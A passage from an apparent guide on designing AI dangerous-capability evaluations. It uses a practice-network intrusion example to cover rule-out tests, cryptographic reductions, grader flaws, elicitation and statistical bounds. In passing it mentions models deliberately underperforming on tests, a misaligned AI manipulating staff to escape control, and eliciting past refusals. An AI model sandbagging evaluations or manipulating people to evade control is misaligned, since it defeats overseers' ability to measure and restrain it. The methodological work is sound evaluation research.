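A method that can decrypt 1 random number in 1,000 can therefore decrypt any message under that key after about 1,000 tries on average. If the method fails on one message after many thousands of tries, it can probably decrypt almost none of the random numbers. A tester can therefore learn about every message under the key from repeated failures on one. The conversion doesn't work across keys, so those failures aren't evidence about messages encrypted with a different N.

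Company networks have no comparable property. Nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary company's network into a random practice network so that breaking into one gives a way to break into the other. Evaluators can randomise names, addresses and passwords, and can reasonably expect an agent able to handle one version to handle the others. But these versions share the same kind of flaw, much as messages can be encrypted under the same key, so failing on all of them is weak evidence about a network with a different kind. The sample therefore needs to include the different kinds of flaw that matter.

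### What cryptographers prove and what they assume

Cryptographers prove the reduction and assume that the proxy is hard. No one has proved that factoring is hard, and Recht calls it one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method for factoring, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of November 25. Such a method would make Rabin's cipher insecure without invalidating his proof.

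Cryptographers can prove that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as another problem, such as factoring, but they have to assume that the problem itself is hard. They have tested that assumption by trying for decades to factor large numbers. Evaluators can test whether an agent fails the proxy, but they have to assume that an agent that fails it can't do the threat task either. They should put comparable effort into testing this assumption, by looking for agents that can do the threat task but not the proxy.

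Even a correct reduction covers only the kinds of attack that its author defined, and Rabin's proof itself contains the method for an attack it doesn't cover. People can also use his cipher to sign documents, which the owner of the key does by finding a square root. An enemy could choose a number k, square it and ask the owner to sign the result. The owner would then be finding the square root that the proof relies on the attacker to find, and half the time the signature would reveal the factors of n. Rabin anticipated this and had the owner add a random ending to each message and scramble it before signing, so that the enemy couldn't control which number's square root the owner found.

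Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) later proved that their signature scheme was secure even if an attacker could ask for signatures on other messages and choose each one after seeing the earlier replies. They noted that no previously published work had proved this. An evaluation would make the equivalent mistake of assuming too weak an attacker if it tested an agent working alone when the real one could get help from an employee.

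Cryptographers disagree about how much such proofs are worth. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began a long dispute in 2004 by arguing that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to security and produces misleading papers. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich replied that their criticism was based on philosophical errors and a misunderstanding of what theoretical cryptography does.

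Published proofs can also contain mistakes. *RSA+* (2023) points out that Boneh and Venkatesan's argument assumes that certain polynomials cannot be factored further, which isn't always true. The assumption holds for RSA with exponent 3 but can fail with exponent 7, for example when one of the primes is 11.

A written definition of an attack makes omissions easier to find, even though the critics are right that a proof doesn't make a system safe. Cryptographers could correct their definition to include an attacker who can request signatures. An evaluator who can't prove anything can still write down what the agent has access to and which routes the argument covers, so critics can look for what is missing.

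### The practice network as a reduction

To prove that the practice task is no harder than robbing the company, the evaluators need a converter. This is a program that takes any agent able to rob the company and uses it to read the file on the practice network. The file contains a random string, which the converter doesn't know at the start. It could work like this:

1. Build a simulated company around the two practice machines, with a way in from the internet, other machines, employees and a security team.
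2. Hide the password for the second machine wherever an intruder might find one.
3. Set the agent to rob the simulated company.
4. When the agent takes the file, read the random string from it.

The converter can hide the password in the simulation because the evaluators provide it as part of the practice task. If they kept it secret, an agent that relied on stolen passwords could rob the real company but would find none to steal in the simulation.

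The simulation also has to be realistic enough that the agent does as well there as at the real company. A model might notice that the company is fake and stop trying. Rabin could prove the equivalent condition for his cipher, because the square of a random number looks exactly like an encrypted random message. Evaluators can't prove it for a simulation, because nobody has an exact definition of a company, or of what it means for a model to be able to do something. They can still collect evidence, for example by asking professional intruders whether they can tell the simulation from a real company.

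The conversion fails completely if the agent persuades an employee to email it the file. At the real company, the employee has a copy. In the simulation, the converter has to write the employee's email, and it doesn't know the random string that the file should contain. A more realistic simulation wouldn't help, because the converter would still need the string, which it is using the agent to find. The proof therefore has to assume that every successful agent reads the file on the second machine. This is true by definition for routes through the network, but false for robbery in general.

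Rabin's proof also differs from a real test in who does the conversion. In the proof, the tester chooses k and does the final calculation, while the attacker only finds square roots and need not know anything about factoring. An evaluator who gives a model only the proxy task leaves the conversion to the model. A model that can do the threat task, breaking Rabin's cipher, but has never come across his proof may therefore fail when asked to factor n, even though the reduction is correct.

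Evaluators can prevent this by supplying the converter. For Rabin's cipher, the converter would be a short program that chooses k, asks the model for a square root and calculates the factor. For the practice network, evaluators can't supply a complete converter without building the simulated company. But they can make the two machines look as they would to an intruder who had already reached that stage, and use ordinary software for any work that the practice task requires but the robbery doesn't.

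## Removing difficulty that the real threat does not have

An agent may have every skill the practice task requires and still fail because of the software around it. Educational testers have a similar problem. If an exam's questions are long and hard to read, students who know the subject but read badly will get low marks. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), calls this *construct-irrelevant difficulty*, where the construct is whatever the examiner wants to measure, and describes the resulting marks as "invalidly low".

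Messick adds that the reading difficulty is legitimate if the examiner wants to predict how students will do at something that requires reading. Similarly, evaluators need to compare the proxy with the real threat to tell whether a difficulty is extraneous. For example, an awkward login screen in the proxy is extraneous unless every intruder would have to get past one on the company's machines.

In a rule-in test, extraneous difficulty only makes a pass more impressive. In a rule-out test, it can make a dangerous model look safe.

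A faulty test can also lead to a true conclusion by luck. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* describes cyber tests that Meta treated as ruling out dangerous capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. According to the post, the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests did not show this.

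### A handicap that looks like safety

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied AI agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments in more than 130 Chinese apps when an agent's next action could be harmful. In one, a user asks for a song, and the app shows a page that requires a paid subscription. It is safe to ask the user before paying and unsafe to tap the subscription button. The researchers counted tapping an irrelevant part of the screen separately, as a failure to do anything useful.

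For 200 of these moments, they gave five models only the user's instruction and the history of earlier actions, without the screenshots.

| Average over five models | With screenshots | Without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 13.0% | 4.1% |
| Safe action | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| Nothing useful | 35.3% | 77.0% |

If we counted only unsafe actions, the models would seem much safer when they couldn't see the screen. This apparent safety would disappear in ordinary use, where a phone agent can see the screen.

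One of the weaker agents, AutoGLM 9B, looked safe even with screenshots, but it mostly did nothing useful. It avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time and took the safe one only 19.0% of the time.

Tang and colleagues wanted to separate caution from incompetence, but their experiment also matters for inability arguments because it shows how evaluators can cause incompetence by withholding something the model would normally have. Even changing the agent's instructions can have this effect. When the researchers told the agents to ask for permission less often, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of doing nothing useful rose from 38.0% to 51.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell slightly.

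Across eight agents, those that were better at ordinary phone tasks also did something useful more often at the risky moments (correlation 0.906). This suggests that failing to do anything useful mostly reflects a lack of ability. But Tang and colleagues warn that these failures have several causes, including unfamiliar apps, trouble reading the screen and badly formatted output. An evaluator therefore has to find out why a model failed.

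### Where extraneous difficulty comes from

Some tasks are broken. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that tests of agents depend on many pieces of software, so there are many places where a bug can make a task unsolvable. A machine may crash, or a necessary file may be missing. Other bugs make a task harder without making it impossible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one that limited models to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, even if they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the affected tests on an earlier model, and its conclusions about risk didn't change.

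A lack of tools or internet access is harder to deal with, because evaluators often restrict both for safety. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. But an agent without internet access can't look up how a program works, which any intruder could do. Evaluators can reduce this handicap by storing manuals and saved web pages on the practice network.

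Whether an obstacle should be removed from a test depends on who would carry out the attack. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that fails a test because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. If the threat is a criminal using an agent, the criminal can solve the puzzle, so the test should not include it. But an agent acting alone may have to get past such puzzles in a real attack.

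A model may also fail because it expresses the right action in the wrong format. When Tang and colleagues measured general phone skills, Claude Opus 4.6's taps landed consistently off target, so they allowed it a larger margin of error than other models. They kept the usual margin in the safety test, so some of Claude's failures there may have been correct choices with badly placed taps. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that practice with a test's format can raise scores that were too low because students didn't know the format. Evaluators can likewise let a model practise the format on harmless tasks.

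#### Correct answers that the grader rejects

The best evidence on faulty grading comes from coding tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model changes the code, and a program grades the change by running tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

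In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original programmers' work. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three, so a model that did exactly what the description said would fail.

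The flawed problems make up about 16% of the set. They matter much more to someone who wants to learn from a model's failures than to someone comparing models' overall scores. If a strong model kept failing a problem in the set, that problem was more likely to be flawed than sound. The flawed share of failures tends to grow as models improve, because they solve the sound problems and keep failing the flawed ones.

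The flaws remained even though three experts had independently checked every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. A model's success also doesn't prove that a problem is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a detail that the problem description left out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered this detail from the software's release notes.

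OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that test's problems are also broken. Some have the opposite flaw and accept incomplete solutions. OpenAI warns that such flaws can lead to misrepresented safety cases.

Graders of agents' behaviour can make similar mistakes. In 98 of the phone study's 2,390 failures to do anything useful, the agent asked the user for guidance, while the answer key listed a particular action on the screen. Tang and colleagues found that counting all 98 as safe would not change the ranking of the models.

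#### Refusals

A test may count a refusal as a failure even though the model might have been able to do the task. An inability argument is about what the model could do without safeguards, so refusals don't support it. Anthropic therefore ran its chemical and biological tests partly on a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards.

Guidelines from ARC Evals, an AI testing organisation now called METR, treat refusals as faults to fix because a little more training would probably remove them. The guidelines also count less obvious cases as refusals, such as when a model wrongly says it can't use the internet, waits for approval that nobody will give, or does part of a job and suggests that someone else finish it.

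#### Artificial puzzles

Test writers sometimes invent a problem because its answer is easy to mark. ProtocolQA, a biology test that several developers have used, tests whether models can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). Ho and Berg object that a person trying to make a weapon could read the correct protocol. They also doubt that the planted errors resemble real ones. A model could fail ProtocolQA and still help such a person by finding the correct protocol and explaining it.

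ProtocolQA may still help somewhat to rule out danger. A model that can't see that an instruction is wrong would probably also struggle to work out why a real experiment had failed. But this is only a correlation, and a rule-out test needs to measure a skill that the threat requires. A better test would give the model the correct protocol and ask it to diagnose mistakes that people have made while following it.

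### Finding and repairing the faults

Evaluators can look for extraneous difficulty in four steps:

1. Ask a person with the right skills to do the task under the same conditions as the model.
2. Run the model and read the record of every failed attempt.
3. Decide whether the set-up or the model caused each failure.
4. Repair the set-up and run the test again.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader. This shows that the task is solvable and the grader works, but not that the agent's tools are enough to solve the task. The person in the first step should therefore use the same tools, instructions and time limit as the agent. ARC Evals notes that people may find a task easier because they have information the agent lacks. If researchers had tried the phone test themselves without screenshots, they would have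 discovered the handicap at once.

Testing a practice task on people can miss difficulties that affect only models, such as interfaces that people use easily but models cannot. ARC Evals also suggests running a reference model whose abilities the evaluators already know. If that model should pass the task but fails, something is probably wrong with the task.

#### Reading the records

A low score doesn't show why a model failed, so evaluators need a detailed record of each run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends including the grader's input, marking scheme and decision as well as the agent's answer. Without these, a reader couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one that the grader rejected. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), researchers used records from the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench to check whether the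 test had worked as intended.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that reading records can reveal cheating and more basic problems with tools and tasks. Anthropic checked all the records from its tests of whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research, looking for faulty tools and environments, refusals, and cheating.

Anthropic advises engineers that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In a rule-out test, the same result would count as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless also has much less reason to investigate the failures than one that wants a high coding score, because finding a fault in the task could undermine its argument.

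Even a developer that looks for faults in its evaluations may find them late. In the Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic says it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and that it isn't confident it has found every such problem. This suggests that other developers' reports that a model failed a task may also contain faults that nobody has noticed.

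Models can help find faulty problems. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 problems. AI agents then investigated the flagged problems by running tests and studying earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. The engineers judged 249 problems broken, while the AI-assisted review identified only 200, so evaluators who rely mainly on AI agents may miss faults that people would find.

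#### Sorting the failures

ARC Evals divides failures into three kinds. A *spurious failure* has nothing to do with the model's ability and has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a crash, a wrong score or a program that cuts off the end of the instructions. A *real failure* has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a technical idea or forgets its goal. A *trade-off* has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix might cause trouble on other tasks. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of time.

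The guidelines give three signs that a mistake by the model itself is spurious: an attentive person without specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, evaluators could train GPT-4 to identify examples of it accurately, and the model makes it repeatedly, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model might always assume that a task is easier than it looks.

Evaluators should repair every spurious failure, then rerun the task, continue the run from the repair, or count the run as a success. They should try to overcome real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave any that still occur in the final test uncorrected. ARC Evals lets evaluators treat trade-offs as either kind of failure, but in a rule-out test they should repair them. An intruder who wants to rob one company needs only a fix that works there, even if that fix is of little use to someone measuring general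 ability.

The sorting gives evaluators a lot of discretion, so a developer could classify too many failures as real. ARC Evals therefore wants a written explanation for every failed run, which an outside reviewer can compare with the record. If the score falls significantly after evaluators remove or redo some runs, ARC Evals treats this as evidence of manipulation. It describes its advice as informed guesses, and it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall neatly into these categories. The categories are still useful because evaluators have to decide which failures to repair, and a written reason makes that decision easier to challenge.

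### Repairing the practice network

In the running example, the agent starts on one machine with a working password for a second, where it has to read a file. In half of the runs, the evaluators also mention the known flaw. Before testing the agent, they ask a security specialist to do the task with the agent's tools. She gets in through the flaw and reads the random string in the file, but the grader rejects her answer because she typed a full stop after it, so the evaluators correct the grader.

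They then run the agent 40 times, and it fails every time. A search of the records shows that it never found the random string, so the grader has not rejected any correct answers. But the records also show that most of the failures say little about the agent's ability:

| What stopped the agent | Runs | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its command tool could not type into the second machine's password prompt | 17 | Set-up | Replace the tool |
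| The second machine had crashed | 8 | Set-up | Check the machine before and during each run |
| It refused to take part in an attack | 5 | Set-up | Use a version without safety training |
| It searched the first machine until its time ran out | 10 | Agent | None |

The specialist had not noticed the problem with the password prompt because she used the flaw instead. The evaluators should have asked her to try both ways in.

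The faults would not have stopped every capable agent. Some would have used the flaw, and others might have written a small program to enter the password. Suppose the set-up would have made half of capable agents fail. With 2% using a bypass route and 5% failing because of weak elicitation or bad luck, the miss rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.95, or about 53%. The agent's failure lowers the estimated probability of danger only from 20% to about 14%. The evaluators had estimated 3.5% because they assumed that extraneous difficulty would stop 5% of capable agents.

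After the repairs, the evaluators run all 40 attempts again. In 29 runs, the agent searches only the first machine. In the other 11, it enters the password with the wrong user name and gives up, although its instructions included the correct user name. The evaluators confirm that the password works and that the second machine was running each time. They can now defend their original 5%, because they have checked the set-up for faults and the remaining failures seem to come from the agent.

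### Removing too much

The evaluators could have dealt with the password prompt by writing a script that logged the agent in to the second machine. The agent would then only have had to open a file. Failure would still be evidence that the agent couldn't rob the company, since robbing it requires opening files. But almost any agent would pass, and the task would no longer test whether the agent could move between machines.

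Messick calls the corresponding fault in exams *construct-irrelevant easiness*. Students may score too high because a question's wording contains a clue, or because they already know the passage in a reading test. In a rule-in test, this could lead evaluators to call a harmless model dangerous. In a rule-out test, harmless models pass sooner and their developers lose the inability argument. If the share of harmless models that pass rises from 20% to 60%, three times as many will need another argument for their safety.

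A test can be too easy in one respect and too hard in another. Ho and Berg make this point about laboratory trials that measure how much AI helps people. The organisers may make success easier by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. But the trials may also be much shorter than a real attempt, and the volunteers may be less determined than an attacker. In a rule-out test these errors don't cancel out, because a single difficulty that the real threat doesn't have can make a capable person or model fail, however much help the test provides elsewhere.

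Evaluators may be unsure whether a difficulty belongs in the test. Messick calls this question "tricky and contentious" even for school exams, where examiners can disagree about whether explaining mathematics clearly is part of knowing it. In a rule-out test, evaluators should usually remove a doubtful difficulty, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is worse than having it pass the test before it has that capability. For example, some companies require a code from an employee's phone at every login, while others don't. Evaluators should leave this requirement out of the practice network, since an agent that can't get the code could still rob a company that doesn't require one.

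## Deciding what counts as failing

After the repairs, the agent failed all 40 attempts on the practice network. An agent that succeeds half the time would almost never fail 40 times in a row, but one that succeeds once in 50 attempts would do so about 45% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to decide the lowest success rate they need to rule out before they can say how many failures are enough.

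### What a run of failures shows

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p in each attempt and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Evaluators look for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher success rate would make so many failures even less likely. That value is the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

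**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

A single failed run is very weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because METR (formerly ARC Evals) has found that results can vary widely between runs even when the agent and its instructions are identical. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for a similar problem. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The same calculation applies to a model's success rate after n failed runs.

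Many AI tests use far fewer runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) ran each task five times under each set of conditions. To exclude lucky successes, it counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it at least twice. That is sensible for tracking progress, but an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would fall short of two successes in 92% of five-run tests. In a rule-out test, one success should count, because the practice file contains a random string and the agent can't read it by luck.

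Evaluators should also count attempts as independent trials only if each one starts again from the beginning. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, not 100. Likewise, an agent that enters 100 passwords in one session has completed only one trial.

The 40 runs on the practice network were split evenly between two sets of instructions, one of which mentioned the known flaw. An attacker would use whichever set worked better, so the upper bound on the agent's success rate should come from that set's 20 runs. At 95% confidence, it is about 14%.

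### How many tries the attacker gets

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all of 60 test runs more often than not. But someone who can use it 100 times has a good chance of at least one success:

**1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%**

Repeated tries are realistic when failures set the attacker back little and nobody notices them. An attacker can test malicious code on a private copy of the target's software, then use only the version that works. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try 100 of them once each. Even a failure on a live network may go unnoticed. When AISI ran AI agents in a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity.

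A failed try may end the attack if it warns the defenders, who can then fix the flaw, change the passwords or call the police. It may also use up something the attacker can't replace, such as an accomplice's access or a scarce laboratory sample.

The 63% figure depends on the tries being independent. If the agent fails at a particular company because it never thinks to look for a second machine, 100 tries may give it little more chance of success than one. If it learns from each failure, its chance may be much higher than the formula implies.

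Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) propose a very strict standard in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. Their threat is an AI system inside a developer that manipulates employees in order to escape control. As an example of sufficient evidence of inability, they suggest 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each test task. If every run fails, the required number of runs is

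**n ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603**

At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 63% chance in 1,000. The standard is therefore strong against an attacker who gets a few dozen tries, but not against one who can try thousands of times.

A developer can afford 4,603 runs on computer tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run on its hacking tasks, even with a large budget, so the total would be about $46,000. The standard seems impractical for manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues say realistic manipulation tests need human participants, and 4,603 half-hour sessions would take about 2,300 hours for each task.

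Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, an attacker with a 0.1% success rate would pay about $10,000 per success. That might deter a student, but not a criminal group expecting a large ransom.

An easy proxy task reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose evaluators want to rule out an agent that could rob the company in 1 of 100 tries. If an agent that passes the part tested on the practice network would complete the rest of the robbery at most one time in five, it must pass that part at least 5% of the time, since 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05. Ruling out a 5% success rate with 99% confidence takes 90 failed runs, whereas ruling out a 1% success rate on the full robbery would take 459. Evaluators have to justify the one-in-five figure, because the reduction depends on it.

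### Setting the pass mark first

The *pass mark* is the result at which evaluators stop treating a model as incapable. It may be a single success on one task or a score on a set of tasks. In a rule-out test, it has to be lower than the score of the weakest dangerous model, because a higher mark would allow dangerous models to fail. A low mark means some harmless models will pass and need another argument for their safety.

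*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting biological and chemical tests of AI models, gives an imaginary example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test will be strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. Science undergraduates score 60%, and answering the questions is probably much easier than helping with real experiments. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability.

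Dassanayake and colleagues would lower the mark further to allow for improvements after release, such as better tools or more training. They also warn that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. For example, a system that plans poorly over the long term but understands people very well might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

If evaluators choose the pass mark after seeing the score, a failure may be no evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Suppose a developer always sets the mark just above its model's score. Every model then fails, however dangerous it is, so the miss rate is 100% and a failure gives no reason to lower the estimate of danger.

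Developers can cause a milder form of the same problem unintentionally. An agent that reads the practice file in 5% of runs has about a 5% chance of failing all of 60 runs. But suppose that whenever the agent succeeds, the evaluators find something wrong with the test, change it and run another 60. If the changes don't affect the agent's success rate, there is about a 38% chance that at least one of ten batches will contain no successes.

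Evaluators need to repair faults in a task. If a fault might have stopped a capable agent from succeeding, that can justify throwing out a failure, but a fault rarely justifies throwing out a success. If the agent succeeded by using a shortcut that doesn't exist in the real threat, evaluators can remove the shortcut and rerun the task, but they should publish both sets of results.

Evaluators should also fix the number of runs in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to check a detector of AI-written text, notes that a different method is needed if the results determine when testing stops. METR allows evaluators to keep adding runs until they are confident that the model is below the threshold, provided that they correct for stopping early. Otherwise they must treat the model as above it. Evaluators can also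 plan to tolerate one success, which would require about 6,640 runs under Dassanayake and colleagues' standard.

Developers have not always stated such rules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions about the model's abilities, or fully described how the developer had tried to get the best performance from the model.

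### What a failure has to survive

More runs don't help if every run uses the same poor instructions. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the model to fail even after the developer has trained it to pass. Evaluators can train it on a specialist's demonstrations, using other practice networks so that it doesn't memorise the answer. Rewarding the agent only when it reads the file would be a weaker method, because an agent that never succeeds never gets a reward to learn from.

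The model also needs to be willing to try. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version trained only to follow instructions, training the model further to show the harmful behaviour, or using prompts that get around its refusals. Under METR's guidelines for getting a model's best performance, an agent should also have, at minimum, room to reason before acting, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for its memory. If evaluators have several versions of a model or its tools, they should use the best one.

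METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This is a reasonable stopping point, since nobody can try every possible prompt, and a second team can test the declaration by trying to get better performance. However, a developer that has barely tried could also honestly make the declaration, so developers should report what they tried.

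Kaur's calculations show why this kind of effort can provide stronger evidence than repetition. In one invented example, a testing procedure brings out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the procedure fails once to bring out the behaviour, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts that a dangerous model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, and an acceptable model half as often, evaluators would need about 4,400 prompts to get equally strong evidence. They have to try their procedure on a model known to have the capability to learn whether it works 90% of the time. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

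A model may also underperform deliberately, so evaluators need separate checks for that.

### Scores rise with the budget

An agent may fail because it reaches its token limit before it finishes. AISI found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. It warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

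Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones, its simulated corporate attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also used its shorter hacking tasks to estimate the longest task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

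AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, and says the operator needs no particular technical sophistication to do this.

But larger budgets don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found average gains of about 12 percentage points on very hard mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test on which evaluators already used large budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely changed one model's results on the Cybench hacking problems. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, and that higher spending didn't reliably improve results on a test of defensive security work.

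A low score is much better evidence of inability if it has stopped rising as the token budget grows, so evaluators can raise the budget until the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On their hacking problems, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

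This check is weak when an agent never succeeds, because its success rate is zero at every budget tested, even if the largest is just below what the agent needs. If evaluators had given models 25 million tokens on The Last Ones and recorded only complete successes, the results would have been a flat line at zero. Evaluators should also record how many steps the agent completes, since that number may rise before the first success.

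### Matching the attacker's resources

How much testing effort is enough depends on who might carry out the attack. McFadyen and colleagues note that high-budget results are informative about well-resourced attackers, while low-budget results show what people with less money could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a similar rule in the EU's AI Code of Practice, which requires developers who sign it to match their testing effort to the abilities of likely misusers and to how people will use the model.

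A criminal who uses a model through the developer's website can write clever prompts and pay for many tokens, but usually can't retrain it however they like. A state that steals the model can do all three. If the developer releases the model openly, so can anyone with enough computing power. Evaluators should also allow for falling prices, since an attack that costs $10,000 when they run the test may cost much less before the developer withdraws the model.

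Short, easy proxies are much cheaper to test thoroughly than long tasks. METR suggests budgeting at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a specialist earns $100 an hour, a half-hour practice task would need $100 per run, and 4,603 runs could cost up to $460,000. The same number of runs of The Last Ones, which would take a specialist about 20 hours, could cost more than $18 million.

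For the practice network, the evaluators write down their rule before testing again. They will train the agent on a specialist's demonstrations from other networks, then run it 90 times with each set of instructions, allowing up to 50 million tokens per run. Even one success will count as a pass. They will also record whether the agent reaches the second machine's login prompt, as it did in 11 of the 40 earlier runs.

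The trained agent fails all 180 runs. It reaches the login prompt in 48 of them, about the same share as before. The evaluators then give it ten times the budget in ten more runs, and it fails all ten. Ten failures alone would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, but the agent also completes no more steps than it did with the smaller budget.

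## Testing across models whether the order holds

The trained agent has failed the practice task 190 times, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that it can't read the file. To conclude that it couldn't rob the company, they also need the claim that any agent able to rob the company could read the file. So far they have only argued for this claim, by building the practice task one change at a time and defending each change. They can also test it by giving many models both the practice task and a harder task that is safe to run, then counting order violations, meaning models that pass the harder task but fail the practice task.

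### Counting violations

For the harder task, the evaluators build an isolated simulated company with 30 machines and AI defenders. An agent succeeds if it gets in from outside and takes a file. The evaluators give 40 models repeated attempts at both tasks, and a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once.

| | Pass the simulated company | Fail the simulated company |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the practice network | 12 | 17 |
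| Fail the practice network | 0 | 11 |

Seventeen models passed only the practice network, which shows that it is easier on average. But only the 12 models that robbed the simulated company could have violated the order, so the violation rate is the number of violations divided by 12, not 40.

None of the 12 failed the practice network, but the true violation rate could still be well above zero. The formula for a run of failed attempts also works here, with models in place of attempts:

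**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%**

If one of the 12 had failed the practice network, the 95% upper bound would be the value of p at which zero or one violation has a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)^12 + 12p(1 − p)^11 = 0.05**

This gives a bound of about 34%. To lower it to 5%, the evaluators would need 59 models that pass the harder task, with none violating the order. That many capable models rarely exist when the harder task is close to the real threat.

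These bounds also assume that the 12 models are independent cases, but developers often build several models from the same data and methods. Suppose the 12 come from four families of three. If models in a family always behave alike, the evaluators really have four cases, and the upper bound rises to 53%. For less extreme similarity, they can borrow a formula that survey statisticians use for people who live in the same household:

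**effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

Here n is the number of models, m is the size of each family, and r is the correlation between members of a family. If r is 0.5, the 12 models count as six independent ones, and the bound is 39%. The evaluators have to guess r because they have seen no violations, so they can't measure how violations cluster.

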